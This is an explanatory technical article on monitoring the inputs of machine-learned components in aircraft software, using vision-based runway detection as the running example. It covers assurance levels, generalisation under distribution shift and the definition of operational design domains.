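# Monitoring the Inputs of Machine-Learning Components in Airborne Software

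## Machine-learned components in aircraft and what reaches their inputs

Input monitoring means checking the data that an aircraft's software uses during flight. It needs separate treatment when part of that software is a machine-learned function, which learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a function is dependable only under conditions like those its designers planned for and trained it on, so the surrounding software must detect when incoming data depart from those conditions or stop arriving. Machine learning already supports commercial flight operations, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, but it has not fully moved into safety-critical roles. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes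 continuing uncertainty about how to use and certify it in those roles.

One well-documented system uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images during approach. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which the Swiss company Daedalean built and studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It gives landing guidance to small aircraft in daylight and good visibility, and its only external sensor is a forward-facing camera. A Cessna carried the prototype on two test flights in Florida in March 2021.

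### From the camera to the pilot

The camera delivers six images a second, each about 12 megapixels. A first neural network locates runways in the full image, and a conventional tracking program links its detections from one image to the next. Once the pilot or the flight plan determines which runway to use, software cuts out the area around it and rescales this crop to 128 × 128 pixels. A second network takes the crop and returns six numbers that describe the runway's outline, including the coordinates of the point where its two sides would meet if extended.

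The software then uses ordinary geometry to compute the aircraft's position and attitude relative to the runway from the six numbers and the runway's true width. The width has to come from a database, because in a single image a narrow runway nearby looks the same as a wide one far away. A filter smooths the successive estimates, and the result goes out on an ARINC bus, a data link over which avionics units exchange messages in a standard format. The pilot's display shows sideways and vertical deviation from the glide path, much like that of a radio-based instrument landing system, with an uncertainty and a validity flag for each value. The prototype also read GPS messages from the bus to help with the initial choice of runway. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes the same general layout in recent vision-based landing systems, which are pipelines that run from runway detection through pose estimation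 (computing position and attitude) to guidance.

An ML model is a trained function, here the network that finds the runway or the one that measures its outline. An ML constituent is one or more models together with their pre-processing and post-processing, treated as one part of an aircraft system. The term is shortened from "AI/ML constituent" in the *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA uses the Daedalean system as a worked example and divides it into three subsystems: the camera, the image processing, and the cockpit display. Only the image processing, which includes a neural network, contains machine learning.

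The distinction matters for monitoring because the model's input differs from the sensor's output. The second network works on a crop made by other software, and Balduzzi and colleagues count a crop as valid only if it contains a runway. If the first network mistakes something else for a runway, the second receives a bad input even though the camera is working properly. The width from the database enters after both networks, so an error in it can make the constituent's output wrong even when every model input is sound.

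### Written rules and learned functions

For conventional avionics software, engineers specify in advance how the program must handle an abnormal input. A requirement for a function that uses radio altitude might call for an "invalid" output whenever the incoming value lies outside the altimeter's range. Programmers implement that requirement in code, and testers run the program with normal values. The tests also cover illegal inputs and anomalous conditions, as Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* notes. DO-178C, the guidance that applicants usually follow to certify airborne software, requires a trace from each requirement to the code that implements it, the test cases that verify the code and the results of those tests (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*).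 A reviewer can therefore point to the line that handles a missing altitude and to the test that exercised it.

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, often millions of them, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the example data. Nobody derives an individual parameter from a requirement or from physics, and the network uses different subsets of the parameters for different inputs. Durand and colleagues therefore conclude that the usual method of tracing requirements to code fails.

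The more immediate difficulty is that a learned function returns an answer for any input of the right shape. The runway-measuring network takes an array of 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 numbers. A picture of a car park in the same format also fits, and the network will compute six runway parameters from it.

The mathematics of a similar network makes this concrete. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, locate the corners of a runway in an image. For each corner their network computes a coarse grid of scores $h_{ij}$, with $i$ for the row and $j$ for the column, and turns the scores into weights. The horizontal position of the corner is the weighted average of the column positions, on a scale from 0 at the left edge of the grid to 1 at the right:

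$$P_{ij}=\frac{e^{h_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{h_{i'j'}}}, \qquad \hat{x}=\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\frac{j}{W-1}$$

Here $W$ is the number of columns, which are numbered from zero. The weights are positive and add up to one whatever the scores are, so $\hat{x}$ always lies between 0 and 1, and no value of it indicates that the corner is absent. If, for example, the image contains no runway and the scores are all equal, the weights are equal too, and the formula and its vertical counterpart place the corner at the exact centre of the image.

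The network also outputs an uncertainty for each corner, but Valentin and colleagues warn against relying on it alone. They expect it to be accurate only on data to which the model generalises well. On unfamiliar data, the model may assign high confidence to predictions that are badly wrong. A detection network can at least return an empty result, but this shows only that it found no runway, not whether the image was fit to use.

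### Severity, probability and assurance levels

The effect of a wrong output depends on how the rest of the aircraft uses it. Safety engineers list each function's failure conditions, which are the ways it can fail and the effects on the aircraft and the people aboard, and sort them by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large aeroplanes, defines five severity classes and the average probability per flight hour allowed for each. Severity also determines the design assurance level, which runs from A, the most rigorous, to E and sets how rigorously developers must work.

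| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people; crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
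| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | about 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | no requirement | E |

At the strict end, a probability of 10⁻⁹ means that nobody expects the event to occur in the operating life of all aeroplanes of a type. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophic condition. At the lenient end, Level E software needs no testing under DO-178C, according to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

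An assurance level addresses mistakes in requirements, design and implementation rather than setting a failure rate. Testing cannot rule out such mistakes in a complex system, so the FAA accepts a disciplined development process in place of exhaustive tests, with more discipline where the consequences of failure are worse. A learned component fits this scheme awkwardly because it can give wrong answers at some steady rate even when its code is correct. Durand and colleagues therefore assign it a maximum probability of failure as well as a level. Their illustrative hazard table classes a failure to detect the runway as major, with level C and a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. Showing by trials alone, with 95% confidence, that a component meets this limit would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a miss.

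The Daedalean study shows how much the classification depends on how the system is used. Balduzzi and colleagues assessed the system twice, first as an aid to a pilot who can see the runway and then, only as an example, as the source of guidance for an autonomous landing.

| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, with an alert | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, no alert | Minor | Hazardous |
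| Guidance wrong, with an alert | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance wrong, no alert | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring gives false alerts | Minor | Minor |

These ratings provide most of the case for monitoring. In an autonomous landing, wrong guidance without an alert can fly the aircraft into the ground. The same error with an alert leads to another landing method or a missed approach, and the rating drops from catastrophic to minor. Safety then depends on the monitor where the network cannot ensure it, so the study assigns the monitoring function the same level as the guidance function, which is C for advice to a pilot and A for autonomy. False alerts rate as minor in both columns, but this assumes that another way to land exists.

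These ratings are judgements, and they vary. EASA considers that the same system, in its advisory role, could contribute to failure conditions up to hazardous, one class above the worst in the FAA study. The difference matters in practice because hazardous conditions correspond to level B, and EASA will not at first accept level A or B items in an ML constituent.

### Three ways an input can be bad

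Valid data can still come from outside the operational design domain, the conditions under which the ML constituent is meant to work. The second Florida flight ended with a landing in light well below what the designers had planned for. The first network found no runway, and the system gave no guidance. That outcome was harmless, but the system can also make the opposite error and detect a runway where there is none. On the first flight, while the aircraft was cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which together resembled a runway with its threshold and far end. The camera was working and the picture was accurate. Difficult conditions do not always cause errors. On the second flight, the system performed well on its first approaches, with the sun in the camera's view and severe glare.

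Corrupted data describe their subject incorrectly. A camera fault or a transmission error can corrupt an image, but in the Florida case the error was in the runway database, which listed a slightly wrong width for one runway. A runway of width $w$ at distance $d$ fills an angle of roughly $w/d$ in the image, so the software calculates the distance by dividing the database width by the measured angle. If the database width is 5% too small, the computed distance and height are also 5% too small, but the ratio of height to distance, which determines the glide path angle, does not change. Balduzzi and colleagues recorded this pattern. The system slightly underestimated distance and height while the glide path angle stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track, so a pilot who watched only the glide path indicator would have had no reason to suspect an error.

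Data can also fail to arrive. At six images a second, a new image is due about every 167 milliseconds, but a loose cable or an overloaded computer can keep it from reaching the software. Later processing steps can also introduce gaps. The prototype's computer could run the first network only once every 1.4 seconds, so between runs the software extrapolated the runway's position in the image from the camera's rotation. In sharp turns it lost the runway for a few seconds. At 70 knots, a plausible approach speed for a small aircraft, the aircraft travels about 50 metres in 1.4 seconds, so an old position that still looks reasonable may already be wrong.

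A timing check is enough to detect a missing image, and comparison with a second source can expose a wrong database entry, but neither detects a problem with a sharp image of a river that arrives on time. Designers monitor inputs because a wrong answer can look plausible, and the output alone then doesn't reveal the error. They also monitor outputs because an input can pass every check and still lead the model to a wrong answer. For this reason, Valentin and colleagues test whether the corners their network finds fit the known shape of the runway.

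## Why accuracy falls outside the training distribution

A model that finds the runway in 99% of test images will do as well in flight only if the flight produces images like those in the test. Generalisation is a model's ability to give correct answers on inputs it did not see in training, and its usual measure is the expected error, or risk. For a model $f$, an input $X$ and the correct answer $Y$, the risk is the probability of a wrong answer when inputs and answers follow a distribution $P$:

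$$R_P(f)=\Pr_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[f(X)\neq Y\right]$$

For a network that outputs measurements, such as the outline of a runway, engineers can count an answer as wrong if it misses the true value by more than a set tolerance. The same model's risk, or expected rate of wrong answers, can differ from one distribution to another, so its risk under the distribution that the training data come from may not hold under others.

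### What a test score guarantees

No one can run a model on every input that a distribution might produce, so engineers estimate the risk from a sample. They set aside $n$ examples that play no part in training or in the choice of model, run the finished model on them and record the share of errors, $\hat R_n(f)$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent measurements, limits how far this share can fall below the true risk. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

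$$R_P(f)\le \hat R_n(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 10,000 test images. At 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$) the second term is 1.2 percentage points, so the true risk is at most 2.2%. The bound holds for a network of any size because it assumes a fixed model and depends only on the model's answers. But halving the margin takes four times as many examples. A margin of 10⁻⁴, the failure limit per approach in Durand and colleagues' illustrative hazard table, would take about 150 million examples, compared with about 30,000 for a trial with no errors.

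Other bounds use the training data and properties of the network, such as the size of its parameters, instead of a test set, but they have a poor record. In *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA on the approval of machine learning, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues list misunderstanding generalisation bounds as a pitfall of current practice. Some measures based on parameter size correlate negatively with generalisation, so the network with the better theoretical score may perform worse on new data.

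Gerchinovitz's *Fondements théoriques du deep learning* states the two assumptions behind guarantees of this kind. The training examples must come independently from one probability distribution, and the model must later operate on data from that same distribution.

Independence is already a problem in testing on the ground, because successive images from one approach show the same runway in the same light through the same camera. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn, 2026) tests an Airbus runway detector on 683 real images from only 38 approaches at 10 airports. With 683 independent examples, the Hoeffding margin at 95% confidence would be 4.7 percentage points. With 38 it would be 20 points, and with 10 it would be 39. The actual margin depends on how much the images from one approach or one airport have in common.

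Fritsch and colleagues include no airport in both the training and test sets. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) similarly splits training and validation data by runway, because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would leak information between the sets. Such splits make the score a fair measure of performance on new runways, but they do not add independent examples.

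The other assumption, that inputs come from the same distribution as the test set, fails in operation. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error only on the distribution that supplied the test set, but what the camera records in flight depends on routes, seasons and weather. Adding more test images from the original distribution does not solve this problem. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, therefore treats a match between the input data and the distribution identified during development as a prerequisite for any performance guarantee on unseen data.

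### The same model in more fog

A small calculation shows how much the average depends on the mix of conditions. Take a model that errs on 1% of clear images and 30% of foggy ones. If a share $q$ of the images is foggy, its average error is

$$R(q)=(1-q)\times 1\%+q\times 30\%$$

With 1% fog, this comes to 0.99% + 0.30% = 1.29%. With 40% fog, it comes to 0.6% + 12% = 12.6%, almost ten times as much. The model and its accuracy in each kind of weather are the same in both cases. Neither average describes a particular flight very well, because an aircraft in fog faces the 30% error rate for as long as the fog lasts.

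Engineers who report the error separately for the two conditions can recompute the average for any mix, but they need enough examples of each. A test set of 10,000 images with 1% fog contains 100 foggy ones, so the Hoeffding margin for the fog error is 12 percentage points.

If a model errs on 1% of the images in a test set with no fog, its error rate on foggy images could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If fog then makes up 40% of operational images, the true overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 40.6%. Testing on another million clear images would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not narrow this range. A test average cannot be used to estimate error under a condition missing from the test without an assumption that links that condition to those present.

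The numbers in this example are invented, but fog does have this kind of effect on airborne vision. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, added computed fog to real photographs of small drones in the sky. Their model of fog mixes the clear brightness $J$ of each pixel with the light $A$ that the fog itself scatters towards the camera:

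$$I=J\,t+A\,(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $d$ is distance and $\beta$ is fog density. The difference in brightness between a drone and a background at the same distance is multiplied by $t$, so distant objects fade first. Pouladi and colleagues scale distance from 0 to 1 and vary $\beta$ from 0.4 to 3.6, which leaves the farthest objects with 67% of their original contrast in the thinnest fog and about 3% in the densest.

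In fog, the detectors got worse mainly by missing drones. Training on foggy images gave the most consistent improvement, while using software to remove fog from images before detection helped most when the detector had trained only on clear images. Designers can therefore reduce the error rate in fog if they anticipate fog.

### Changed appearance, new content and missing data

A change like the one in the fog calculation is usually called covariate shift. The inputs change in appearance or frequency, but the correct answer for a given input stays the same. Typical causes are weather, lighting and sensor characteristics, according to Dario and colleagues. In a semantic shift, the content of the scene is new: a class of object absent from the training data, an unfamiliar attribute of a known object, or an unusual interaction between objects. A closed runway with large crosses painted on it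 would be a semantic shift for a model trained only on open runways. Even if the image is sharp, the training examples don't establish what the crosses mean.

A covariate shift can be fairly harmless if the training data cover every condition and only the proportions change. Engineers can then weight the error rate measured in each condition by that condition's new share. This method fails in regions of the input space with no data, because there is no measured rate to weight. Training does not target errors in those regions either, because it adjusts the parameters only to reduce errors on the training examples.

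### Bounding the error on a new distribution

Learning theory does offer a bound for a model that moves from one distribution to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived it for classifiers with two possible answers, such as "runway" and "no runway". Let $S$ be the source distribution, which supplied the training data, and $T$ the target distribution, on which the model $h$ will operate. Their errors are $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$, and

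$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

The set $\mathcal H$ contains every function that training could have produced, for example one network design with all possible parameter values. The divergence term measures how differently these functions can behave on the two distributions:

$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\left|\Pr_S[h\neq h']-\Pr_T[h\neq h']\right|$$

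Computing it means finding the two functions in the set whose rate of disagreement differs most between the source and the target. The result lies between 0 and 2. The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, the smallest sum $\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ that any single function $h^*$ in the set can reach. If $\lambda$ is large, no function in the set works well on both distributions, however much source data is available.

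On the target, $h$ can err only where $h^*$ errs or where $h$ and $h^*$ disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their disagreement rate on the target. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them errs, so their disagreement rate there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities proves the bound.

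The bound rarely gives a usable number for images. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a divergence of this type by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. A classifier can easily tell day from night, or simulator images from camera images, so the estimated divergence is large. If some pair of functions in $\mathcal H$ disagrees on every target image and on no source image, half the divergence equals 1, and the bound permits an error of 100% or more. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that the search over all pairs is often computationally intractable, and that the bound has to hold for the worst function in the set, although the engineer cares about only one. Estimating the best joint error also requires correctly labelled target images, and an engineer who had those could measure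 the model's error on them directly.

Finite samples add their own penalty. With $m$ unlabelled images from each distribution, the bound grows by

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2D\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $D$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in $\mathcal H$ can label in every possible way. With 10,000 images from each distribution and a VC dimension of only 100, which is tiny for a neural network, this term alone is about 1.8 at 95% confidence. An error rate cannot exceed 1.

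Rosenfeld and Garg propose a tighter bound for a given model. They train a second function, the critic, to agree with the model on source images and disagree with it on target images. If the critic can't disagree much more on the target than on the source, the model's error should not rise much either. They tested two versions of the bound on 11 image benchmarks, and these held in 99% and 100% of cases, excluding models trained to hide the difference between source and target. Estimates from four earlier methods were at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. The new bounds were conservative, and differed from the true error by an average of 15 and 28 percentage points.

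This success depends on the assumption that the critic's disagreement grows at least as much between source and target as the model's true error does. Rosenfeld and Garg state that any bound on error under a shift requires some assumption. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and Liu (2025) have since proved that existing training objectives for such critics can fail to find the greatest disagreement, so the resulting bound may be too low. They offer a corrected objective. Even with a perfect critic, the method needs a sample of target images, so it can't cover weather that no camera has recorded.

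### Shortcuts, simulators and night landings

One reason accuracy falls is that a model can rely on shortcut features, which predict the right answer in the training data but are not part of what makes it right. Pavement colour and texture are good clues to a runway by day, but they mostly disappear at night, while the lights still trace the runway's shape. If texture and shape work equally well on the training images, nothing in the training procedure favours shape.

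In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) measured how well runway detectors work at night. They trained detectors on real daytime images taken from an aircraft, on images from the flight simulator X-Plane 12, and on both. They tested the detectors on 200 real daytime and 200 real night images from eight airports that appeared in no training set. They scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more runways, makes fewer false detections and places its boxes more accurately.

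| Training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, all by day | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| 10,000 simulated, half at night | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Real and simulated, mixed at random | 66.77 | 43.38 |
| Real and simulated, with an extra step that aligns their internal features | 67.50 | 43.75 |

The detector trained only on real daytime images lost about three quarters of its score at night. Simulated night images appear to recover much of the loss, but the better detectors also trained on many more images, from 199 airports instead of 19, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulated images. A large gap between day and night scores remains in every row. It could come from differences between simulated and real lights or from the difficulty of the task, and the scores aren't enough to distinguish between these causes.

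A detector trained only on simulated daytime images scored 59.04 on real ones, about the same as the detector trained on real images. This result is more surprising because engineers usually expect a loss when moving from simulated to real images, which they call the synthetic-to-real gap. Chigot and colleagues suggest that earlier training on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, had already given the network features suited to real images.

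*LARD 2.0* compares eleven runway detectors of identical design, trained on different combinations of five image sources (three virtual globes and two flight simulators). The detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane and poorly on the other four sources, probably because it had fitted the simulator's runway models and textures. Detectors trained on satellite images from either ArcGIS or Bing Maps did fairly well on images from the other. Training on all five sources gave the best average performance.

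X-Plane images thus led to a brittle detector in one study and a competitive one in the other. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies differ in detector design, airports and test images, and *LARD 2.0* measures transfer between synthetic sources, not from synthetic to real. But they show that knowing a model was trained on simulated images is a poor way to predict its performance, so it has to be tested on real images from the intended conditions.

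### Extrapolation and misplaced confidence

Even a model that has learned no shortcuts must produce an answer where it has no data. Many functions fit the same training examples equally well and differ everywhere else, so the answer there depends on the design of the network and the details of training. Many networks use the ReLU function, $\max(0,t)$, which replaces negative intermediate values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions and computes a linear function plus a constant, $f(x)=Vx+a$, in each. If it learns a sine wave from examples on a limited interval, its output becomes a straight line far enough outside that interval.

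A classifier usually converts its scores for the possible classes into confidences that add up to one, using the same formula that Valentin and colleagues' corner-finding network uses to turn scores into weights.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input $x$, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100% as $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger number $\alpha$. Once $\alpha$ is large enough, the scaled input stays in a region where each class's score changes linearly with $\alpha$, and the score with the largest slope pulls ahead of the rest. If the gap between two classes' scores is $0.5\alpha$, the confidence rises from 62% at $\alpha=1$ to 99.3% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=20$, even as the input becomes less like anything in the training data.

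The theorem applies only to networks that are piecewise linear as described above, which excludes those with smooth activation functions. No region may give two classes identical rows in the matrix $V$, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement for a normally trained network. The inputs must also be able to grow without limit. A camera's pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

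In separate image tests, Hein and colleagues measured the confidence of a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its confidence averaged 95% on its own test images, 80% on pictures of house numbers, where every possible answer was wrong, and 83% on smoothed random noise. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the test photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. The problem varies from network to network. One trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of only 46% on noise.

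So confidence contains some information about unfamiliarity, but too little to rely on. Rescaling the confidences afterwards does not remove the effect that the theorem describes. Hein and colleagues had more success with a training method that penalises high confidence on noise images. It cut the photograph network's confidence on house numbers to 26%, but confidence on photographs of other kinds of objects stayed at 76%. The second result is more worrying for a landing system, because its unfamiliar images will often look much like its familiar ones.

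### Correct answers outside the data, errors inside

A model does not always fail as soon as it leaves its training data. One *LARD 2.0* detector was trained to find only runways that the aircraft was in position to land on. In testing, it also found 4,632 of 8,178 runways for which the aircraft's position or attitude was somewhat outside the planned ranges, though no such runway had been a target in its training. A second detector, trained with such runways as targets, found 7,808. It is debatable whether the first detector's extra detections count as successes, since its specification did not require them.

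Models also fail on familiar inputs. In the fog example, when 1% of images are foggy, clear images account for 0.99 of the 1.29 percentage points of error, or about three quarters of all mistakes. A perfect fog detector would catch none of these. Dario and colleagues, who tested monitors on deliberately corrupted runway images, therefore distinguish between inputs unlike the training data and out-of-model-scope inputs. An input is out of model scope if a particular model gives an unacceptable answer on it, however familiar it looks.

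## The operational design domain and the kinds of data in and around it

Engineers need a written description of the conditions that designers planned for to decide whether an input lies outside them. EASA asks for two such descriptions. The operational domain (OD) is the set of operating conditions in which the whole system, for example a landing aid with its camera, software and display, should work as intended. The operational design domain (ODD) covers only the ML constituent, in more detail. It lists the operating parameters that matter to the constituent, such as brightness or distance to the runway, along with each one's range, distribution and dependencies on the others.

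Aircraft manufacturers already record operating conditions, but EASA considers the existing practice too informal for systems that contain machine learning, and the system-level description too coarse for choosing training data. A pilot can decide when to use a landing aid from the description "daylight and good visibility", but someone collecting images needs to know how dark an image may be. The ODD has to specify such limits because it guides both data collection during development and data monitoring in flight. These definitions come from the second issue of EASA's guidance, published in 2024. EASA has since released a proposed third issue for consultation, with a wider scope that includes reinforcement learning.

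### From the aircraft to the model

Aerospace engineers routinely allocate requirements, dividing what the aircraft must do among its systems, then among their subsystems, and finally among individual items of hardware and software. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, do the same with operating conditions. They start from the flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly. They express speed as a Mach number, the ratio of true airspeed to the local speed of sound. A subsystem that works only during take-off needs only the low, slow part of the envelope. The ML constituent inside it is allocated all or part of that region, and the model inside the constituent is allocated all or part of the constituent's region, so the constituent and the model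 each have their own ODD.

A model's ODD is often narrower than the OD of the system around it. EASA gives the example of an ODD with stricter weather limits, so that the model operates only where it meets its requirements. Another function or the pilot then has to handle the remaining weather conditions. In exceptional cases, a range in the ODD may be wider than in the OD, because training on a wider range can improve the model.

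Allocation can also replace one parameter with another. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, give an example from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). PYCASX is a research system that warns pilots of an impending collision with another aircraft. It uses neural networks to compress tables of advice that would otherwise take up too much memory on certified avionics hardware. The system's OD includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 ft. One of its constituents, VCAS, advises the pilot to climb or descend, and for that purpose only the height difference between the two aircraft matters. Its ODD therefore replaces absolute altitude with relative altitude, from −10,000 to 10,000 ft. The limit is 10,000 ft because that is the largest gap the two aircraft can close in the 60 seconds VCAS looks ahead, with each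 climbing or descending at up to 5,000 ft per minute.

### Ranges, distributions and dependencies

Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, wind, rain and dust, and, for optical sensors, brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters describe the aircraft itself, such as its altitude, Mach number, pitch and roll. System health parameters specify whether the function must work only when there are no faults or also after one, such as a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. For the runway-finding network, the three groups might include fog density, distance to the threshold and the state of the camera lens, respectively. Health is probably the easiest group to neglect, because most flights that supply training data are made in aircraft without faults.

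Some parameters have no sensor that measures them directly. Werner and colleagues give the weather in a camera image as an example and add a column to their ODD tables for the source of each parameter. The column is useful because software in flight can check a parameter's limit only if it can measure or infer that parameter.

A range gives the values that may occur but not how often they occur. In the earlier fog calculation, the average error rose almost tenfold as fog became more common, yet both mixes of weather fit an ODD that permits fog. An accuracy figure for the whole ODD therefore needs a distribution for fog. If a fleet moves to a foggier region, the figure can become invalid even though conditions stay within the permitted range.

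Dependencies between parameters matter because a list of separate ranges allows every combination of values, and real operations rarely include them all. An ODD for take-off might allow Mach numbers from 0 and altitudes up to 15,000 ft. If these ranges are independent, they include an aircraft standing still on a runway at 15,000 ft, where no airport exists. EASA therefore lets the range of one parameter depend on the value of another. Otherwise, the ODD contains combinations for which nobody can collect data, and a monitor that checks each value separately will accept them.

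### A take-off example

Kaakai and colleagues use similar numbers. Their constituent operates during take-off, at Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 ft. There are too few data on take-offs below sea level to train a model, so they restrict the model to 0 ft and above. The constituent must still produce a correct result between −1,300 and 0 ft, but by some means other than the model.

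Possible inputs can be sorted into six categories. A nominal point lies in the interior of the operational design domain, an edge case has exactly one parameter at its limit, and a corner case has two or more parameters at their limits. An outlier lies outside the domain. An inlier is a wrong value that an error has placed inside the domain. A novelty satisfies every listed limit but would lie outside the domain if the list of parameters were complete.

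| Input as received | For the model | For the constituent | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | Nominal | Nominal | Use the model, except in regions where it performs poorly |
| Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal | Use the model, with a check for extreme values |
| Mach 0.4 at 0 ft | Feasible corner case | Edge case | Use the model, with the same check and a fallback ready |
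| Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Feasible corner case | Keep the input from the model and use another function |
| Mach 0.45 at 5,000 ft | Outlier | Outlier | Keep the input from the constituent, use a function without machine learning, and record the case |
| Mach 0 at 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case | Treat as an outlier |
| Mach 0.35 at 2,000 ft, when the true altitude is 20,000 ft | Inlier | Inlier | Compare the altitude with an independent source |
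| Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in unusually warm air | Novelty | Novelty | Catch outputs that go out of range, and add temperature to the ODD |

A data point's category can differ between the model's domain and the constituent's domain. An aircraft at Mach 0.1 and 0 ft is at the model's lower altitude limit but well inside the constituent's limits. At Mach 0.4 and −1,300 ft, the constituent must process the input correctly without passing it to the model. A single accept-or-reject decision for the whole constituent would either send this input to the model or leave it unprocessed. The software therefore needs a check before the model and a second path that processes inputs without it.

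A model can perform poorly even on some nominal inputs, either particular ones that its developers know from testing or those in small regions of the domain that the tests missed. Kaakai and colleagues suggest detecting the known cases and sending them to another function, and watching for drift in the distribution of the rest. They expect correct behaviour on edge cases and feasible corner cases too, but list malfunction as a possible effect there. Malfunction is plausible in these cases because a model at the limit of its domain has training examples on only one side.

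A simple range check does not exclude the infeasible corner case, because the speed and the altitude are each within their allowed ranges. Only a rule that links the two excludes it. In practice, such a reading would probably mean a sensor fault.

An outlier can mean that the aircraft is operating outside its intended conditions or that the specification is wrong. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. If the designers never intended the function for cargo aircraft, Mach 0.45 is a proper outlier. If they did, a requirement is missing, and the domain in actual operation extends to Mach 0.5. In both cases, the software should not pass the input to the model, because the model was not trained on data at that speed. Kaakai and colleagues want engineers to analyse recorded outliers and change the ODD where necessary. Changing the limit does not improve the model's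 performance at Mach 0.45, so the change also requires new data and probably retraining.

EASA uses some of the same words differently. It defines an edge case as a situation that is rare with respect to one parameter, and a corner case as one that is rare with respect to each of at least two parameters. A take-off from 9,000 ft is well within the limits of the example, but few airports are that high, so it could be an edge case for EASA and a nominal point for Kaakai and colleagues. Software can recognise a value at a limit by comparing two numbers, but to recognise a rare value it needs the parameter's distribution.

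### Errors that pass every check

Inliers and novelties both look like nominal data. In the inlier example, the aircraft is at 20,000 ft, outside the take-off domain, but a scaling error turns this into 2,000 ft. The monitor accepts the value because it is inside the domain, and the model computes its output for the wrong altitude. EASA's example is a temperature recorded in Fahrenheit where the software expects Celsius. The slightly wrong runway width on the Florida flights was a similar error, because the number was plausible enough that no range check would have rejected it.

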